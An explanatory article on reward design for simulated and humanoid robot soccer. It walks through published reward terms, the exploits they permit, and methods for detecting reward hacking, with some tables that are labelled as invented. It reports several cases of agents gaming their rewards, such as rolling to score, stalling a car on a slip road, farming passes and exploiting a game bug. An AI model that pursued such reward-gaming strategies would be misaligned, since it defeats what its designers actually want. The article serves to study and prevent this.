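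More than half of the 200 rewards also included a bonus for clean overtaking or for gaining places. The published descriptions of these bonuses don't mention an equal penalty for losing places. Sophy's reward has one, which stops it from profiting by falling back and overtaking again. The researchers report no such behaviour, but a designer should check whether generated code rewards it.

The test could also miss some bad driving. A hard shove may involve less contact time than a gentle scrape, and a car taking a shortcut fast spends less time off the course than one taking it slowly. Sophy's original off-course penalty grew with the square of the car's speed, so it penalised fast shortcuts more heavily. The researchers kept only the middle half of 100 races for each agent, so rare crashes may not have counted.

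The search saves a designer's time but requires a lot of computation. Fully training a Sophy agent takes about ten days on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStations. Each candidate trained for a fifth as long, so the 20 candidates in a search needed about 40 days on that equipment, not counting the final training.

### Choosing how to select a reward

A designer who used such a loop for soccer would need a way to choose between candidate rewards. The earlier example of a player who can either touch the ball on every second step or score shows how much the method of choosing matters. Suppose the discount factor is 0.999, a language model proposes two touch bonuses, and the designer stops each test after 500 steps, a limit the agent doesn't anticipate.

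| Proposed touch bonus | Best policy | Touches in the test | Goals in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Keep touching the ball | 250 | 0 |
| 0.001 | Score after 20 steps | 10 at most | 1 |

If the loop selects rewards by touches, it keeps the larger bonus, and the language model will try to increase touching further in the next round, so the search favors rewards that lead to farming touches. Selecting by goals avoids this by keeping the smaller bonus, and population-based tuning of reward weights relies on match results for the same reason.

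Selecting on goals can still miss an agent that watches the clock, farms touches and scores just before time runs out. Full matches are a better test because the agent could have used the time it spent on touches to score again. Results could be measured with the goals-only reward in Google Research Football, which Baghi and colleagues built on, and two teams can't both improve their results on it by farming. But match results would still favour a kick that passes one leg through the other, or a goalkeeper that wins by confusing its opponent.

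Match results are also a sparse reward, so if none of the first 16 agents can score, they all look equally bad. A designer may then be tempted to select on ball contact, but it is safer to test early candidates on an easier task that still counts goals, such as shooting at an empty net.

An agent can also rank first by luck. Suppose 16 equally good agents play ten matches each, and the standard deviation of their goal difference per match is 2. Each agent's ten-match average then has a standard deviation of about 0.63, and the top-ranked agent will typically look about 1.1 goals per match better than it is. The designer should replay the leading candidates in fresh matches before passing one of their rewards back to the language model. Otherwise, the model may spend the next round refining a reward whose agent was only lucky.

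## How humanoid soccer rewards are put together

A humanoid soccer player has to stay upright, reach the ball, kick it accurately and avoid breaking its own gears, so its reward needs more terms than the reward for a player in a video game. An exploit that looks obvious in one term may not raise the total reward once other terms penalize it, so a designer has to read the whole reward.

### DeepMind's one-against-one players

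Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the full reward for DeepMind's OP3 players, 51-centimetre robots that play one against one on a pitch 5 metres long. The robot acts 40 times a second, an episode lasts up to 50 seconds, and the discount factor is 0.99. The final reward has eight terms:

| Term | Reward |
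|---|---|
| Scoring | 1,000 |
| Conceding | −1,000 |
| Velocity towards the ball | 0.05 × speed, every step |
| Forward velocity | 0.1 × speed, every step |
| Upright posture | up to 0.02 every step |
| Knee torque | −0.01 × torque, every step |
| Lying down, out of bounds or in the goal area | −0.5 every step |
| Interfering with the opponent | up to −1 every step |

The researchers don't give a unit for speed in the reward, but they use metres per second elsewhere. If the reward does too, each metre run towards the ball adds 0.05 × 40 = 2, and a goal is worth as much as running 500 metres towards the ball. At the real robot's top measured average of 0.57 metres per second, covering that distance would take about 35,000 time steps, or nearly 15 minutes. The simulated robot is a little slower, at 0.51 metres per second. If it ran at the ball for a whole episode and stayed upright, it would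 collect about 193 from the two velocity terms and the posture term, less than a fifth of the reward for a goal.

After discounting, a goal ten seconds (400 steps) away is worth only 18 now, while running forever is worth about 10. The two rewards rarely conflict, because a robot has to run to the ball to score. But the small terms probably matter so much early in training because a goal is always far off then.

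Haarnoja and colleagues tested the velocity rewards by removing them. Without the cruder reward, for forward velocity, a robot facing an untrained opponent learned nothing. Without the reward for moving towards the ball, it learned more slowly at first but ended up slightly better. In the full game, removing the reward for moving towards the ball made the final agent slightly worse, so that reward's effect on the final standard of play was small and inconsistent.

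The researchers added the posture and torque terms because of problems they saw on real robots. The agent leaned forward as it walked, which was faster but often made the real robot fall. Its violent steps and kicks also broke gears in the robot's knees.

The interference term is a penalty meant to discourage fouls, and it applies within a metre of the opponent. It equals the cosine of the angle between the robot's velocity and the direction of the opponent. Running straight at the opponent therefore brings a penalty of 1 per step, about 13 times the reward for running, while moving sideways brings none. As written, the formula also gives a reward of up to 1 per step for moving away, because the cosine turns negative. It ignores speed, so a robot could gain reward overall by moving away slowly and returning quickly. Haarnoja and colleagues report no such behaviour, and their code may stop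 the penalty at zero, but a designer who copies the term should make sure the penalty cannot go negative.

### Rolling to the ball and standing still

The researchers first trained two skills separately, getting up from the ground and scoring against an opponent that falls over almost immediately. A new agent then learned the whole game. Initially, training pulled its actions towards those of whichever skill suited the situation. Once its expected return passed a threshold, it trained on the reward alone.

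Without the separate skills, training went wrong in two ways. Agents rewarded only for goals scored and conceded never learned to get up. Instead, they rolled to the ball and knocked it into the goal with a leg. Agents with the full set of shaping rewards, including the penalty for lying on the ground, got up but then stood still and never scored.

Robots that stood still had failed to learn behavior that would have earned more reward. A standing robot earns 0.02 per step for its posture, about a fifth of what it would earn by also running at the ball, and it forgoes the reward for scoring. Haarnoja and colleagues say that learning to get up and to play at the same time made exploration too difficult.

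A more specific reason, judging by the weights, is probably that a beginner that can't yet score earns more reward by not trying to walk. Running at the ball adds about 0.077 per step to what a standing robot earns. Even the fully trained robot needs 0.73 seconds, or 29 steps, to get up in simulation, and it loses about 15 in penalties and missed posture reward. It has to run for about 200 steps, or five seconds, between falls to break even. A beginner is slower and falls more often, so it loses more than it gains.

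Rolling is harder to classify because it produced goals, and the reward was for goals alone, however the robot moved. But the researchers describe it as a poor local optimum, so it too was mainly a learning failure. If rolling had been the quickest way to score, it would have been a hack, and more training would have reinforced it. The full reward cancels all positive terms while the robot is on the ground, so a goal scored lying down earns no reward.

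A published reward formula may not match the code. The printed reward for the get-up skill is the negative of a product of two scores, each of which equals 1 when the robot matches the target pose, so a perfect match would get the lowest reward. The real robot got up in every trial, so the error is presumably in the paper and not in the code.

### Distance rewards with and without a charge for retreat

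Most humanoid rewards pay the robot for getting closer to the ball. A signed reward also charges it for moving away. Each step then pays a weight w times the fall in distance, so every distance between the start and the finish appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If the distance is d₀ at the start and d_N after N steps, the rewards add up, before discounting, to

w(d₀ − d_N)

A robot that steps half a metre back and half a metre forward gains nothing.

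A one-sided reward ignores each retreat, as the reward for Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle did, so the same half-metre shuffle earns 0.5w each time.

A reward based on the robot's velocity can be farmed even if it is signed. *Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for Soccer skills* (2025) rewards a humanoid called Bez for its own velocity towards the ball plus the ball's velocity towards the goal. Both are signed, and the ball's part cancels out as above because the goal doesn't move. Bez's part may not cancel out, since its target is the moving ball. If Bez nudged the ball around a circle with a radius of 1 metre and followed close behind, it would be rewarded for about 6 metres of approach per lap without getting any closer. A reward for the change in distance to the ball would be zero.

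Haarnoja and colleagues reward velocity in the same way and don't say whether the robot loses reward for retreating. This is less important because their reward for a goal is large, but it matters much more when the distance terms are large.

### When three centimetres are worth a goal

In *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.2-metre robot to find a ball with its own camera and kick it into a goal. They gave scoring a reward weight of 15, getting closer to the ball 50, and moving the ball closer to the goal 500. If distances are in metres, moving the ball 3 centimetres towards the goal earns as much as scoring.

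Wang and colleagues use potential-based shaping, with the distances as potentials, so the robot gains reward when a distance shrinks and loses it when the distance grows. They chose this form to keep the behaviour directed at scoring. If only the gains counted, these weights would let a robot step 30 centimetres back and forth and earn the equivalent of a goal each time. The weights also resolve a conflict that Hausknecht and Stone faced, which is that kicking the ball towards the goal also sends it away from the robot. For each metre the ball travels straight at the goal, the robot loses 50 for being further from the ball but gains 500 for the ball being closer to the goal.

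The rewards at the end of an attempt still need checking. When the ball goes out, the simulator puts a new one on the pitch and leaves the robot where it is. Wang and colleagues don't say whether the robot keeps the credit for the old ball's progress. Suppose it does, and it shoots from 7 metres straight in front of a goal 2.6 metres wide. A shot down the middle earns about 3,515, a shot just inside the post about 2,865, and a shot that misses by 10 centimetres 2,800. The robot would learn to aim because the distance term favours the centre of the goal, and the reward for scoring would hardly matter. If the simulator takes the credit back, as the theorem requires, the only difference between a goal and a miss is the reward of 15 for scoring.

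The results show no sign that the robot learned to neglect scoring. In simulation, it scored about 90 per cent of the time from positions near the goal. The team that used this controller as one of its modules won two competitions in 2025, scoring 76 goals and conceding 11.

The other weights are harder to interpret because those in different groups can't be compared directly. Wang and colleagues train one network to estimate future reward from the three goal-related terms and another for everything else. They then bring the two learning signals to a common scale and combine them in a ratio of two to one. They did this because rare, large goal rewards were overwhelming the other terms. The robot earns 3 for every time step it stays on its feet, or 150 per second, but this can't be treated as equivalent to ten goals a second, even though the weights alone suggest it. This also makes the reward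 harder to audit, because a designer can no longer add up the terms to find out which behaviour earns the most.

A penalty of 100 for staying nearly motionless for a second presumably offsets the survival reward, although a robot could avoid the penalty by shuffling on the spot. Another term gives 20 for moving the foot sideways while it touches the ball, to encourage kicks with the inside of the foot. A robot could in principle get this reward by rubbing the ball, much as Andre and Teller's robot vibrated against the ball. Wang and colleagues don't report either shuffling or rubbing.

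They report one exploit, which appeared when they removed the reward for resembling recorded human movement. The robot kicked aggressively, with rapid alternating steps. They warn that such a policy can earn "high task rewards in simulation while producing physically implausible motions". This is reward hacking if the designer wants a kick that a real robot can perform.

### Capping the speed of the ball

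In *Learning Agile Striker Skills for Humanoid Soccer Robots from Noisy Sensory Input*, Xu, Seo and colleagues (2025) use the ball's velocity towards the goal as the main kicking reward, with a weight of 4 and a cap of 6 metres per second. They don't reward goals themselves. They added the cap to stop the agent "exploiting the objective by generating excessively large ball velocities", but don't say whether they had seen this happen.

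The cap applies only to movement towards the goal. If the ball travels 5 metres forward at 10 metres per second, the robot gets credit for 3 metres. If the ball then rolls back the same distance at 5 metres per second, the robot loses credit for all 5, so moving the ball back and forth earns nothing or loses reward. If the designer instead removed the penalty for backward movement, the same loop would earn reward.

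The weights also change between stages of training. While the robot learns to chase the ball, it earns up to 2 for matching a target speed, up to 2 for turning correctly and nothing for the ball's velocity. When it learns to kick, the chasing rewards fall to 0.5 each and the rewards for swinging its feet and arms disappear. Without these changes, a robot that already chases well would have an incentive to keep walking for reward.

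Xu and colleagues still saw sharp turns and overly violent kicks. They explain that when an agent is about to kick, the large expected reward outweighs the penalties in the weighted sum for rough movement, which would deter it at other times. They therefore remove rough movement from the sum and limit it at every step to 1.5 times the average for walking. The table compares this limit with ordinary penalties in simulation.

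| Control of rough movement | Shots scored | Energy use |
|---|---|---|
| Limit at every step | 79.5% | 109 joules per second |
| Ordinary penalties | 64.8% | 256 joules per second |
| Penalties increased by half | 43.4% | 186 joules per second |

Larger penalties made the robot move more calmly but score much less well. The limit improved both movement and scoring but made kicks slower. On the real robot, the policy scored in 10 of 15 attempts.

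### Switching terms on and off

A single policy that walks, dribbles, traps and kicks needs rewards that contradict each other. Several designs from 2026 handle this by gating, which multiplies each reward term by 1 when it should apply and by 0 otherwise.

Syarubany, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Locomotion-Grounded Humanoid Soccer*, first trained a robot to walk on command and then added seven kicks, each based on a video of a person. In walking mode, every kicking term is exactly zero. The researchers compared this with leaving some of the reward for copying the kick switched on:

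| Copying reward left on while walking | Error in forward speed | Error in backward speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 m/s | 0.46 m/s |
| One tenth | 0.38 m/s | 0.58 m/s |
| Half | 0.67 m/s | 0.79 m/s |

This is probably because a robot told to walk backwards could still earn some reward by moving like the person in the video. The comparison covers one kick and one training run, so it doesn't show that a full set of kicks needs a gate of exactly zero.

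In kicking mode, the robot earns a reward for staying up, but the researchers cut this reward to a tenth until the robot touches the ball. They say they did this so that "standing still is not viable." A light tap would restore the full reward, so contact is a weak test of a kick. The robot can gain only a limited amount this way, because control returns to walking when the recorded kick ends.

A larger concern is that, in the five training runs with records, copying the video supplied 76 to 85 per cent of the positive reward in kicking mode, while shooting supplied 10 to 15 per cent. A robot could therefore copy the kick well, ignore where it was told to aim and lose little reward. The final policy did often ignore the aim. When the target turned by 10 degrees, the shot typically turned by 0.2 to 8.8 degrees, depending on the kick.

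The split in rewards may have contributed to this, but Syarubany and colleagues mainly blame the step that merges seven specialist policies into one. Average success at landing the ball within half a metre of the target fell from 33.2 per cent for the specialists to 15.4 per cent for the merged policy. Raising the shooting weight was not a solution, because the robot could no longer stay on its feet when they tried this in an earlier version.

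*Playing Soccer Like Humans Do* uses separate reward terms for each skill. A command selects moving, dribbling, trapping or kicking, and the policy receives only that skill's terms, plus a shared set for posture and smooth movement. According to the paper, training on kicking and trapping at once would push the policy in opposite directions, because kicking should speed the ball up and trapping should slow it down.

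The kicking reward multiplies its scores for ball speed, direction and upright posture, so a zero for any of them makes the whole reward zero. If the scores were added instead, a robot could fall over while shooting and still be rewarded for speed and direction. The dribbling reward counts only while the robot has possession, which presumably stops it from earning reward by kicking the ball away at the requested speed and letting it roll.

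Multiplying scores together, or making them very strict, can leave an untrained agent with nothing to learn from. The main dribbling term gives up to 8 per step, but a ball moving in the right direction at half the requested speed gets only 6 per cent of the maximum, and one at a tenth of the requested speed gets about 0.01 per cent. Agents trained on these rewards without recorded human movement succeeded in 94 per cent of kicking episodes but none of the dribbling episodes. Their average error in ball speed was almost 100 per cent, about the same as if the ball had not moved. This looks like a failure to learn, which the nearly flat reward probably helps to explain. With a policy built on human movement, the robot dribbled successfully 90 per cent of the time.

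A robot can open some gates through its own actions. In the trapping reward, it earns at most 0.75 per step before it touches the ball. Afterwards it earns 1.5 per step even if the ball keeps rolling, and up to 3 if the ball stops. The final policy tended to block fast passes with an outstretched leg, and the ball bounced too far away. A reward for contact would encourage that, but other versions trained on the same reward trapped the ball much more reliably, so the reward can't be the main cause.

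### What switching costs

Rewarding each skill separately leaves the transitions between skills unrewarded. A robot earns nothing for ending a trap in a good position to kick, because the kicking terms are off at that point. In Syarubany and colleagues' tests, the robot landed 17.0 per cent of shots near the target when it started from rest and 11.9 per cent when it entered the kick at full speed. Its fall rate rose from 0.7 to 4.2 per cent.

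*Playing Soccer Like Humans Do* deals with this by starting 30 per cent of training episodes where an episode of another skill ended. Success at kicking immediately after dribbling rose from 78.0 to 87.5 per cent. The change also reduced success at trapping from an ordinary start from 98 to 83 per cent.

A gate also requires something to choose the skill. In both designs an external command does this, so the robot can't pick whichever skill earns the most reward. If a higher-level policy learned to give the commands, the designer would have to reward it for results on the pitch, because a policy rewarded with the sum of the gated rewards could keep choosing the easiest skill.

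### Changing the reward as the robot improves

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Banana Kick*, change the reward during training to teach a robot to bend the ball through the air. The robot starts with an ordinary kick that it learned from human movement, and that kick gives the ball no spin. The reward for a spin of ω is

1 − exp(−ω² / σ²)

where σ sets how much spin the robot needs for a good score. The slope of this curve is zero when ω is zero, whatever the value of σ. A larger weight doesn't help either, since it multiplies a slope of zero. A robot that never spins the ball gets no hint that a little spin would be better.

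The reward for striking the right spot on the ball had a similar problem. It was exp(−e² / σ²), where e is the distance from the desired spot. The ordinary kick missed by 15.8 centimetres on average, and σ was 2 centimetres, so the reward was effectively zero and would stay there even if the foot came a centimetre closer. With σ widened to 10 centimetres, coming a centimetre closer raises the reward from about 0.08 to 0.11. After the researchers' method made this change, the average miss fell to 4.5 centimetres and spin rose from zero to 12.7 radians per second, or about two turns per second.

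The method chooses such changes automatically by looking for a small adjustment that makes the reward more sensitive to the kicks the robot currently produces. It then trains on the new reward and keeps the result only if the targeted physical measurements improve by a set amount and the robot still uses the correct foot at least 85 per cent of the time. Otherwise it goes back to the previous policy and tries a smaller change. Because the reward keeps changing, Zhang and colleagues judge all policies by one fixed score and by how many kicks meet all four targets, for contact point, foot speed across the ball, spin and alignment.

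| Training method | Spin (radians per second) | Ball speed (m/s) | Kicks meeting all targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 11.5 | 8.7 | 50.9% |
| Curriculum based on learning progress | 11.6 | 8.6 | 15.2% |
| No ranking of changes by sensitivity | 13.2 | 8.4 | 0.07% |
| No test before accepting changes | 1.9 | 10.1 | 0% |
| Final reward from the start | 0 | 8.3 | 0% |

The version with the most spin almost never met all the targets, and the version with the fastest ball hardly spun it. A designer who looked only at spin or only at ball speed would have picked the wrong policy. Zhang and colleagues don't call these cases reward hacking. Both versions also did worse on the fixed score, so by that standard they are learning failures.

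The fixed score is also a proxy, because no part of it measures how far the ball bends. Of its 1,525 points, 1,000 are for contact with the right spot and only 125 are for spin. The researchers checked the bend separately. In simulation the ball's path typically bowed sideways by 38 centimetres, and in 30 trials on a real robot it bent in the same direction.

### Terms, exploits and safeguards

Researchers observed four of the behaviours in the table below: rolling, standing still, kicking violently, and spinning the ball while missing the other targets. The other exploits follow from the formulas, and none of the papers reports them.

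| Term | Purpose | Possible exploit | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals only | Reward the real task | Roll to the ball and knock it in | Cancel rewards while the robot is on the ground |
| Approaching the ball | Get the robot to the ball | Step back and forth, or chase a ball in circles | Reward the signed change in distance |
| Forward speed | Encourage walking | Run about without playing | Keep the total for an episode well below a goal |
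| Staying upright, with a penalty for falling | Protect the robot | Stand still | Teach getting up and playing separately first |
| Ball's progress towards the goal | Guide shooting | Keep the credit for near misses | Take back the credit when the ball goes out |
| Ball speed | Encourage firm kicks | Kick violently | Cap forward speed and limit rough movement at every step |
| Avoiding the opponent | Prevent fouls | Creep away to collect a bonus | Stop the penalty at zero |
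| Bonus after contact | Move on from approach to control | Tap the ball early | Make the bonus depend on where the ball goes |
| Spin | Teach a curved kick | Spin the ball and miss the other targets | Require all the targets together |

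## Testing whether a trained agent plays the game or the reward

A rising reward curve looks the same whether an agent is learning soccer or learning to exploit its reward, so a designer needs evidence besides the total reward to tell the two apart. Most of this evidence takes little effort to collect if the designer plans for it before training starts.

### Log every reward term

An increase in one reward term can hide a fall in another, so the designer should log each term separately. This takes almost no extra work, because the program already calculates the terms before adding them up.

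The log below is invented. It describes a soccer team that gets 1 for each goal it scores, −1 for each goal it concedes, 0.05 for each completed pass, a signed reward for moving the ball towards the opponents' goal, and a penalty for effort. The designer saves the policy four times during training, and each saved policy plays 100 matches against the same frozen opponents. The figures are averages per match.

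| | 10 million steps | 20 million | 30 million | 40 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals scored | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Goals conceded | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Completed passes | 12 | 24 | 60 | 110 |
| Reward from goals | −0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Reward from passes | 0.6 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| Reward from ball progress | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Penalty for effort | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
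| **Total reward** | **−0.4** | **2.2** | **3.5** | **5.1** |

Total reward rises throughout training, so a designer who plotted only the total would keep the last policy, but the team scores the most goals at 20 million steps. From then until 40 million steps, the total rises by 2.9. Reward from passes rises by 4.3, more than the whole increase, and lower effort adds 0.2, while reward from goals falls by 1.3 and reward from ball progress falls by 0.3.

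The total reward rose as play got worse, so this looks like reward hacking rather than a learning failure. The designer should also log discounted totals, since those are usually closer to what training maximises.

To confirm the cause, the designer can resume training from the policy at 20 million steps, several times with the passing bonus and several times without it. If goals fall only in the runs with the bonus, the bonus caused the decline.

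If the reward multiplies several scores together, the designer should log each score. If the program rescales groups of terms before combining them, the log should include the rescaled values, which matter more than the original weights.

A log shows which rewards the agent collected, but not how much reward it predicted for each action. Reward decomposition shows those predictions. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) presents a version in which the agent learns a separate value estimate for each type of reward, and these estimates add up to the action's value. A chart shows the estimates for each action, with one bar per reward type. In front of an open goal, the invented team's chart might show 0.7 for goals and 0.3 for later passes if the agent shoots, and 0.2 for goals and 2.1 for passes if it passes back.

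*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combines these estimates with summaries of the agent's behaviour. On a simulated highway, the agent learned about as well with separate estimates as with a single one. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) applies the method to robot control, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several systems that use it alongside other explanations. The estimates can be wrong, so a designer should check them against the rewards the agent actually collects.

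### Keep a measure that training never uses

The designer also needs a measure of good play that isn't used in training. For soccer, a good choice is goal difference against a fixed set of opponents the agent has never trained against. The opponents have to stay fixed because the number of goals in self-play can fall just from both sides defending better.

The test also needs enough matches to rule out luck. If the standard deviation of the goal difference is again 2 per match, the invented team's fall of 1.3 could easily be due to chance with ten matches per policy, but not with 100.

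An agent's success rate can rise while a particular failure also becomes more common. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from Robometer, a model that judges camera images. They scored the results separately, using the simulator's record of which drawer had moved. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. When the reward came from the simulator's record of task completion instead, the success rate rose by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by only 1.6.

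The same pattern appeared on a physical robot, which opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 per cent of trials before this training, 24.2 per cent after training on Robometer, and 10.0 per cent after training on task completion. All the trained policies would have looked good to a designer who counted only successes. In soccer, the equivalent precaution is to count own goals, fouls, falls and balls kicked out of play as well as goals.

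Robometer had also passed an ordinary accuracy test. Given a randomly chosen success and failure, it scored the success higher 85 per cent of the time. Most failures in the test were attempts that got nowhere, which are easy to recognise. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, accuracy fell to 54 per cent, barely better than chance.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for the best policy when training is constrained to keep the agent close to its starting policy. The formula multiplies each outcome's starting frequency by exp(score / β), where β sets how strong the constraint is, then rescales the frequencies to add up to 100 per cent. The next table applies the formula to invented soccer attacks, with β = 0.5.

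| How the attack ends | Score from the reward model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.8 | 10% | 24% |
| Holding the ball by the corner flag | 0.7 | 10% | 19% |
| Losing the ball | 0.2 | 80% | 57% |

The reward model ranks the outcomes sensibly, with goals at the top. Holding the ball by the corner flag still becomes nearly twice as common, because it mostly replaces attacks that lose the ball.

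This gives designers a check they can run before training. They let the starting policy play, sort the episodes by outcome and compare the average rewards. An unwanted outcome is likely to become more common if its average reward is well above that of the outcomes it would replace. In a block-stacking task, Luo and colleagues predicted in which of three layouts Robometer training would make a robot stack the wrong block more often. The rate rose from 20 to 69 per cent in that layout and didn't rise in the other two. The check can't reveal an exploit that the starting policy never produces.

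### The held-out measure is also a proxy

Judging an agent by goal difference may only replace one proxy with another, because goal difference isn't the same as good soccer. The 2023 Robot Air Hockey Challenge shows that even match results can be a poor measure of play. The organisers wanted policies that were safe to run on real robot arms, so they sorted the two sides in each match into safety classes and compared scores only if both were in the same class (Liu, Günster and colleagues, 2024, *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge*). One team, AJoy, won a match in which its opponent outscored it 57–2. It won five of its 11 matches while scoring 10 goals and conceding 357.

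The rule makes sense for expensive robots, but a designer who chose policies by matches won under it might get a robot that moves safely and barely plays.

A flawed measure can still be useful if it isn't used to train or select the agent. Training pushes the agent to exploit errors in its reward because doing so raises its return. Errors in a measure that training never uses don't create this pressure. The invented team passes the ball endlessly because passes earn reward, and there is no reason to expect this to inflate its goal difference too.

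Testing an agent on a held-out measure fails if the measure and the reward share a fault. For example, a kick that passes one simulated leg through the other may raise both. The test also fails once the designer uses the measure to make decisions, such as choosing the best of 50 saved policies by goal difference, or redesigning the reward ten times and keeping the version that scores best. A designer can keep two sets of opponents, one for making choices and one for a final test, and replace the final set after using it a few times.

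### Watch the episodes with the highest reward

Someone also has to watch the agent play. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour and found that judgements become less trustworthy as they become easier to obtain and more frequent. Human judgement is among the most direct measures of what the designer wants, but collecting it for every episode takes too much work.

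Choosing episodes to watch at random is inefficient. If an exploit occurs in 2 per cent of episodes, a random sample of 20 will miss it two times in three. If the exploit earns a large reward, sorting episodes by total reward will put it at the top of the list. Sorting by each reward term can also reveal an exploit that adds too little to stand out in the total. The designer should still watch a few ordinary episodes, since an agent that uses the exploit in every match has no unusual ones.

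Averages can hide this kind of behaviour. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) rewarded agents in the Atari game River Raid for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game kept running, which earned them a high reward. The reward still seemed to work, because larger networks generally flew better and scored more points.

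Automatic detectors can help choose which episodes to watch. Shihab (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, tested detectors for six kinds of hacking on 15,247 training episodes from Atari games, simulated robots and other tasks. The detectors found 81.7 per cent of the hacks, and 78.4 per cent of their alarms were correct.

The share of correct alarms depends on how common hacking is. Suppose a fifth of the test episodes contained a hack. If the same detectors were used where only 2 per cent of episodes contain one, about 23 per cent of their alarms would be correct. That is good enough for choosing which videos to watch, but not for rejecting agents automatically.

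Designers can test their detection methods by planting an exploit. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) does this in text games for language models, so that a program can determine with certainty whether an agent used the exploit. In soccer, a designer could reward every touch of the ball in one small patch of the pitch, then see whether they can tell from the logs and videos what the agent is doing there.

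### Change one condition at a time

Changing the conditions can show what the agent's success depends on. If the agent can see the clock, the designer can start it near the ball with the clock showing only a few seconds left. An agent that has been farming a bonus may then attack and score, which shows that it can. If the agent can't see the clock, the designer can continue training with a lower discount factor. If its play improves, it was probably collecting a bonus repeatedly.

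Tests against new opponents should include one team with a different style and one that stands still. An agent that can't score against a motionless team hasn't learned to attack. If it beats only opponents that react to it, it may be winning by confusing them.

A designer can test the physics without a real robot by altering the simulator, as the air hockey organisers did. Teams developed their agents in an ideal simulator, and Liu and colleagues scored them in another with noisy observations, disturbances to the puck, an imperfect robot model and moments when the system lost track of the puck. Testing each change separately showed that losing track of the puck and disturbing its movement hurt performance most, while the imperfect robot model had little effect.

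Some agents did slightly better with one of the faults switched on. Liu and colleagues attribute part of this to chance, and suggest that a disturbed puck sometimes ended up in positions the agent handled better. Small changes in either direction therefore mean little without many repetitions.

They also found that agents that had learned safety limits from penalties could obey them in familiar conditions but break them badly in unfamiliar ones. A penalty that looks effective in the training log also needs to be tested outside the training conditions.

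If an agent's performance collapses when a condition is changed, the agent depended on that condition, but the collapse doesn't show that it was exploiting the reward. A striker that learned to play the game as intended may also miss more often when it loses sight of the ball. Changing the physics also fails to expose some exploits, such as passing the ball back and forth for reward, which works under any physics.

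### What a test can prove

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition that makes the limits of testing clearer. Let J₁ be a policy's expected return under the true reward and J₂ its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies A and B for which

J₁(A) < J₁(B)  and  J₂(A) > J₂(B)

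Switching from B to A raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. In the invented log, the total reward rises from 2.2 to 5.1 between 20 and 40 million steps, while the goal difference falls from 1.0 to −0.3. If goal difference is the true aim, these two policies prove that the reward is hackable.

Proving that a reward is safe is much harder. Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable as long as the robot doesn't randomize which rooms it cleans. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more.

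Even the safe version fails if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only when a coin lands heads, earns 0.5 on average under both rewards. A robot that cleans only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. The coin toss therefore scores higher under the proxy, even though the owner prefers the clean kitchen.

The general argument is similar. Suppose policies A and B tie on the proxy, but B scores higher on the true reward. If A is changed very slightly towards a policy with a higher proxy score, A then beats B on the proxy but still scores lower on the true reward, so the rewards are hackable. (If no policy scores higher than A on the proxy, changing B slightly towards a policy that scores lower has the same effect.) To avoid this, every tie on one reward must also be a tie on the other. Since the rewards also can't rank any two policies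 in opposite orders, they must rank all policies the same way.

In this simple argument, the agent can choose at random between whole policies. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for ordinary policies that choose actions at random in each state. The only exceptions are trivial rewards, which rate every policy equally. Considering only near-best policies on the proxy doesn't help, because small changes are still possible within that group. Potential-based shaping passes the test because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

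For a finite set of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to the true reward. For instance, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired reward is not hackable relative to a set of two policies, the newly trained one and a reference. A designer's tests also cover a finite set, the saved policies. If reward and goal difference rank those policies in the same order, that does not guarantee they will agree on the next one.

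Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is strict. Under it, a reward is hackable even if its only flaw is that it undervalues some brilliant behaviour that training would never find. A hackable reward may therefore work well in practice. Their proofs also assume a finite number of states and actions.

### When a more capable agent behaves worse

A reward that works for a small network can fail for a larger one. Pan and colleagues built nine imperfect proxy rewards across four simulations, covering traffic, a pandemic, blood glucose and River Raid. They trained networks of very different sizes on each proxy and measured the proxy and true rewards. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. In four of those, it fell abruptly at a certain size.

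In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The true aim was short journey times, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones stopped the car on the slip road. This kept the average speed high because the many cars already on the motorway never had to slow down, but the stopped car never finished its journey.

A designer who tested only small networks would have had no warning of the hacking. A strong correlation between proxy and true reward was not enough to prevent it either.

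Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one task, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

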